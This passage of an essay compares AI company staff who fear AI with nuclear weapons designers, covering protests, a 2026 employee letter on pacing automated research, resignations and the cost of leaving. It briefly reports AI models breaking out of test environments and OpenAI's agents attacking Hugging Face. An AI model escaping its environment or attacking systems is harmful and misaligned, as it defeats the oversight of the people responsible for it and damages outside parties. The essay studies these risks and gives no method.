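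Brown could at least point to 43 years without a nuclear war, but these employees have no comparable record to cite because the powerful AI they fear does not exist yet.

### Sharing the protesters' fear

When Gusterson asked weapons scientists whether anyone would ever use their weapons, they told him of course not. Hubinger answered a similar question with a probability of more than 10 per cent. Some weapons scientists, including Sylvia, were afraid, but most of the designers disagreed with the protesters about how dangerous the work was. At Anthropic, at least some of the staff agree with the protesters about the danger but disagree with them about what to do.

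A protester's sign about extinction tells Hubinger nothing new, which changes what a protest can achieve. We also can't credit protest with his opinion, since by Zarkesh's account Anthropic was founded on the belief that AI was dangerous. An employee who shares the protesters' fear and keeps working may have had that fear before the protests, even if he looks like a clear case of absorption.

The company agrees with part of the protesters' case. In its filing, it said that letting AI systems design their successors without supervision would not be safe, and it mentioned possible policy changes to keep humans in control. The protesters want a ban, with or without supervision. Jack Kahn said in 1982 that Livermore and its blockaders had similar goals and different approaches. The company and its protesters have more in common than that, because they fear the same specific danger.

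Outsiders may find it worse for AI company employees to agree with protesters that AI is dangerous than to deny it. Marchers in July carried a sign calling AI a weapon of mass destruction. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport, who thinks much of the talk about AI is hype, was appalled that Anthropic employees had publicly claimed that they were building such a weapon and probably could not avoid deploying it by accident, yet had no interest in stopping. His complaint would not apply to a nuclear weapons designer who sincerely believed that his bomb would never go off. It seems fair if the argument for building AI is bad, but if the argument is good, the employees are right to tell people about the danger and try to reduce it.

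A 10 per cent risk also makes small effects important. With about eight billion people alive, reducing the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point would save 800,000 lives on average, and raising it by as much would lose the same number. An employee who believes Hubinger's figure therefore has strong reasons to care whether his work reduces the risk or adds to it. But he can't measure an effect that small, just as the war protester at Livermore couldn't work out his effect on the chance of nuclear war.

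### A product people use every day

A weapons designer could call his work harmless because his warheads stayed in their silos, but AI employees cannot make that argument because people use their products all day. The employees use the products too. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said in September that Claude wrote 90 per cent of its own code. IBTimes UK cites a report in which METR, an AI safety organisation, found that AI was already speeding up the company's research.

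Employees therefore have a justification that Livermore's designers did not, because a model that might one day be dangerous already helps people write programs. But a model can also do harm when it works as intended. Hunter Glenn, who marched in July and helped to organise the September protest, lost his job as a copywriter soon after his employer started using AI tools. He told the Los Angeles Times that he was nonetheless more worried about civilisation.

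Daily use of AI models also tests some of the employees' beliefs. When the models in Marks's account broke out of their test environments, the developers learned something about how well they could control them. Only a war could have tested the weapons scientists' central belief in this way. But a chatbot that behaves well for years doesn't show that a far more capable system will, so everyday success could give AI employees false comfort, as a successful test explosion in Nevada may have done for warhead designers.

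The campaign to end nuclear testing threatened Livermore's main product, and a pause on training new models would hurt AI companies in a similar way. But a ban on recursive self-improvement alone would still let them sell their existing models and build new ones with people in charge, so an employee could support it without wanting his company to close.

### Arguing in public

Marks and Hubinger wrote under their own names while working at Anthropic. Weapons scientists who disagreed in public could expect official disapproval, or to be fired, as James Doyle was. AI companies also have secrets, and an employee presumably can't describe an unreleased model to a protester. But he can say how likely he thinks extinction is, which is what the protester most wants to know.

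Even so, employees' public arguments are limited evidence of how much disagreement AI companies will tolerate. Marks and Hubinger said things close to what their company had said itself. It takes more courage for a current employee to say that the company should stop, and Zarkesh published his criticism only after he had left. Employees' letters and resignations are better evidence.

Openness at Anthropic should at least prevent the pluralistic ignorance that Gusterson seems to have found at Livermore, because a frightened employee can read that his senior colleagues are frightened too. Yet Zarkesh says that few people leave the company, so secrecy and silence may not have been the main reasons weapons scientists stayed. The comparison is rough, because AI employees have shares to lose and an argument for staying that grows stronger the more they worry. Zarkesh had that argument, and his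 colleagues talked openly about the danger, but he changed his mind mostly after he left, during hundreds of conversations with people who worked elsewhere.

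## Dissent and resignations at AI companies compared with the weapons laboratories

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a joint letter about the danger of losing control of AI (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). At Livermore, Hugh DeWitt and Ray Kidder had criticised the laboratory as individuals, and Los Alamos dismissed James Doyle after he wrote an article on his own. The AI employees had their companies' support, which made the letter much safer to sign but also less of a protest.

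### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone can understand or control it. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody can make everyone slow down together. The signers' only request is that the US government support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research. By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026).

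Seventeen days before the letter came out, marchers in San Francisco had asked the head of each major AI company to commit to a pause if every other company did the same. The letter's signers instead asked a government to make it possible to slow down later. ABC11's headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), leaves out this difference. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

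Still, the marchers need the tools the letter asks for. A company that promised to pause if its rivals did would have to check that they had paused, and nobody can yet do this reliably. But the letter sets no deadline and doesn't say how dangerous AI would have to become before anyone should use the tools, so a company could support the request for years and carry on as before.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the letter. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* quotes OpenAI's view that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Anthropic said its research on AI that improves itself pointed to the same need. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. An employee takes little risk by signing what the chief executive has signed, so the letter is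 weak evidence of how much disagreement the companies would tolerate. The equivalent at Livermore would have been the director and a thousand of his staff asking Washington for better ways to verify a test ban, but in 1993 the laboratory directors went to Washington to argue for more tests.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the letter's wording because people could sign without holding any particular view of the risks. If so, the signatures aren't good evidence for the conclusion he drew from the letter, that many employees were "terrified" of what might happen next. The signers' personal comments are better evidence, but only 76 of the first 1,171 signers had published one. Leo Gao of OpenAI called the situation a "deadly race" and compared it to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, wrote that he didn't know what form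 the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

Employees have also written letters that their companies had more reason to dislike. Nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged their employers to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on how it could use AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon at the time, and Google later signed a deal. The letter is better evidence that employees can object in public, but it also suggests that objecting may achieve little.

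### The people who resigned

Alex Turner worked on alignment at Google DeepMind for more than two years. Before he resigned, he got more than 250 employees to back a petition about the Pentagon deal and sent the company's leaders a 25-page alternative, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*. In July 2026 he announced that he had left because the deal contained no binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner objects that nothing binds it to that position.

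Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly when it came close to building AI as capable as people. OpenAI's exit agreement required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although by his account the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After journalists published the terms that May, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by them. OpenAI dropped the threat to people's shares and released most former employees from their promise.

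OpenAI lost several other safety researchers that year. One of them, Jan Leike, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He now works at Anthropic and signed the July letter.

Departures from Anthropic came later. Mrinank Sharma, who led its research on safeguards, left in February 2026 and said the world was in "peril". Zarkesh resigned around August, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

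Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned on 8 September after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ printed the posts announcing his resignation in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the risks. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly and so wanted to get there first. He thought this was too arrogant a gamble for a private company to take on everyone's behalf.

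Coxon told Axios (*Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He worried that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. Isaac Trotts had likewise left Livermore over what he expected its weapons programme to do next.

At least two people have left OpenAI since then. David Robinson wrote about his departure in The Atlantic in October. Matias (2026), who knows and admires him, took his departure as a sign that Robinson thought the problem too endemic to solve from inside. According to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (*ओपनएआई के शोधकर्ता ने दिया इस्तीफा*), a researcher named McCoy resigned in December after concluding that the work there wasn't helping to prevent a future in which machines rule people and people have no say in what happens to them. McCoy feared this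 outcome and thought it more likely than extinction.

None of these people is known to have cited protests among their reasons. Kokotajlo left before the hunger strikes and marches at the companies' offices began. Coxon did not mention protesters in his posts or to Axios, though he did mention the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which he thought had made agreements between American companies easier to reach. Zarkesh says that conversations with people outside the company strengthened his doubts. The outsiders McCoy credited were people who had responded well to a conference McCoy was organising on how humans and AI might develop together.

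### What it costs to leave

Anthropic employees own none of their shares until they have worked there for six months. Coxon left after four, so he gave up all of his, though he kept his shares in OpenAI. He pointed out that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which answers people who suspect that talk of extinction is marketing.

Shares give an employee the most reason to stay before he owns them. Once he owns them, they can make leaving easier. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, described many OpenAI and Anthropic employees as "soon-to-be billionaires and decamillionaires". Someone with ten million dollars can resign on principle and never need another salary, while Andreas Toupadakis left Livermore for part-time teaching and had no health insurance. A Livermore pension grew with each year of service, but nobody could get rich from one. However,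 a rich former employee whose money is still in the company's shares would lose some of it by persuading the public that the company is dangerous.

Anthropic may also try to hire people who care less about money. Interviewers have asked candidates how they would feel if the company's stock became worthless, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026). The evidence comes partly from an anonymous site for employees, where one candidate wrote of answering that they would not be happy and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Interviewers can't reliably identify people who would give up a fortune this way, because any candidate who wants the job can guess what to say.

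AI researchers have more employers to choose from than weapons designers, who had only two laboratories. Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Coxon worked at both. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI and started Anthropic because they thought OpenAI gave too little attention to safety, according to IT之家. An unhappy weapons designer could not have raised the money to start a warhead company. But an AI researcher who objects to the race itself would still be contributing to it at a rival company.

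Secrecy limits what people can say after leaving a weapons laboratory or an AI company. A weapons scientist who revealed classified information could go to prison, while an AI researcher who reveals a trade secret is more likely to face a lawsuit. AI researchers can also discuss much of what worries them without revealing trade secrets, whereas a warhead designer's best arguments were more likely to be classified. Zarkesh, for example, wrote under his own name about Anthropic's strategy, its attitude to rivals and how its staff reason. He says companies guard technical details most closely, such as how well each new model predicts text and how fast that is improving.

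Since January 2026, California law has barred large AI developers from punishing employees responsible for managing serious safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or within the company. The protection is narrow. It doesn't cover someone who posts his fears on X, and it might not have covered a pretraining researcher such as Coxon. At Los Alamos, the laboratory cleared Doyle's article before he published it, but he still lost his job.

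Employees who stay at Anthropic have gained one formal way to object. The company's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed to sell shares, describes a class of stock that gives employees other than the co-founders a vote on certain limited matters but no share of the profits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust that appoints most of the company's directors, so employees could use their votes to weaken a body meant to keep the company responsible. The founders will control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other questions, so employees who disagree with them can't force a change.

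### An audience for the leaver

Coxon's posts had more than 115 million views within about a day. Campaigners had helped Trotts and Toupadakis reach journalists, but on a far smaller scale. Coxon went from unknown researcher to well-known critic "literally overnight", according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, and alarmed people in Congress.

He was also lucky in his timing, which a researcher who resigns next year can't count on. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four occasions since 2023 when more senior people gave similar warnings and got less attention. The Hugging Face attack probably helped, since the public had just learned that AI agents could break into a real company. Chief executives then added to the attention by calling for a slowdown themselves, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in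 *AISN #81*.

The prospect of an audience could still affect an employee's decision to resign. Resigning quietly costs him his salary and changes little, because the company can replace him. If millions of people might read his reasons, he can believe that leaving will do more good than staying. Coxon nevertheless advised other researchers to use their position to "call for different conditions", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. Nine days later, marchers outside OpenAI asked researchers to quit.

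### Whether protest causes resignations

Several people resigned in 2026, the year of the largest marches, but the timing doesn't show that protesters persuaded them to leave. Coxon and Kokotajlo attended the protest outside Anthropic in November, after they had resigned. People who have resigned over AI risk have an obvious reason to join a march about it, whether or not protesters influenced their decision to resign.

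Events inside the companies can also explain both the protests and the resignations. Altman called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). News like that could lead one person to join a march and another to resign, even if neither had heard of the other.

The fact that people don't mention protest is weaker evidence than it seems that protest didn't influence them. A researcher who wants the public to trust his judgement has good reason to cite what he saw at work, and might leave out the hunger striker he walked past every morning. He might not know how much the protest affected him. Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", because that would make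 it harder to hire and keep people. Outside critics could help staff reach that conclusion without being named in a resignation letter. Wiblin gives no figures on departures.

Departure rates would help to test whether protests lead employees to resign. If 10 per cent of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees left each year, about ten would leave each week. A protest that led five people to resign would then be hard to detect, because the weekly number would vary by three or four anyway. If only 2 per cent left each year, or about two a week, five more would stand out. Zarkesh says that not many people leave Anthropic, so its records may be good enough for the test.

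A researcher would also need something to compare the numbers with. Google DeepMind could compare resignations at its London office, where Michael Trazzi held his hunger strike in 2025, with those at its other offices. The November protest at Anthropic would be a poor choice, because the company's shares began trading the same day, which gave many employees another reason to consider leaving. Surveys could detect smaller effects. A company could ask staff anonymously, a week before an announced march and again a week after, whether they had considered resigning and whether they had seen or read about the march. Without such figures, the best guess is that protest has directly caused few resignations or none, and that it may have made some employees more willing to act on doubts they already had.

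### Whether resignations leave a more committed workforce

Employees who stay sometimes argue that if worried people resign, the company will be left to people who don't worry. As a prediction about Anthropic's whole staff, this is probably wrong, because too few people have left. Suppose that 1,000 of its 5,300 employees are seriously worried and 20 of them resign. The worried share falls from 18.9 to 18.6 per cent. If the company then hires 1,000 people, 100 of them worried, the share falls to 17.2 per cent, a drop more than four times as large as the one the resignations caused.

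The people who leave may not be the most worried. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, answered Coxon's warning with "Jacob is correct here", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), and stayed in his job. Both men feared that AI could kill everyone, but they disagreed about whether Anthropic was making that less likely. Coxon's departure may therefore have removed someone who doubted the company without much reducing the fear of AI there. It may also have made some colleagues more willing to speak, as Hubinger and Samuel Marks did.

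The prediction is more plausible for a small team. If ten of the thirty people who check a company's models for danger resign, the team loses a third of its members and perhaps its leader. OpenAI's losses in 2024 were mostly people who did this kind of work. Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought the risks were much better understood at Anthropic, which is what we would expect if worried researchers had been moving there from OpenAI. But this is one person's impression, and the two companies may always have attracted different recruits. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer signed the July letter, so some of its leaders were still concerned.

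Resignations can weaken internal dissent even if they barely change the staff's average opinion. Managers have reason to take a complaint seriously when it comes from someone prepared to resign. Once that person has left, the remaining critics may be people the company knows will stay whatever it does. Kidder never resigned and still had influence, which is a reason not to overstate this effect.

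To test the prediction, a company would have to survey the same people repeatedly, asking how likely they thought a catastrophe was and whether the company should keep building more powerful models. It could then compare the earlier answers of people who left with those of their colleagues, and see whether the people who stayed changed their answers after the others had gone. Comparing this year's staff with last year's could not separate people who had changed their minds from new hires who had always thought differently. Anthropic already runs internal staff surveys, so it could add these questions.
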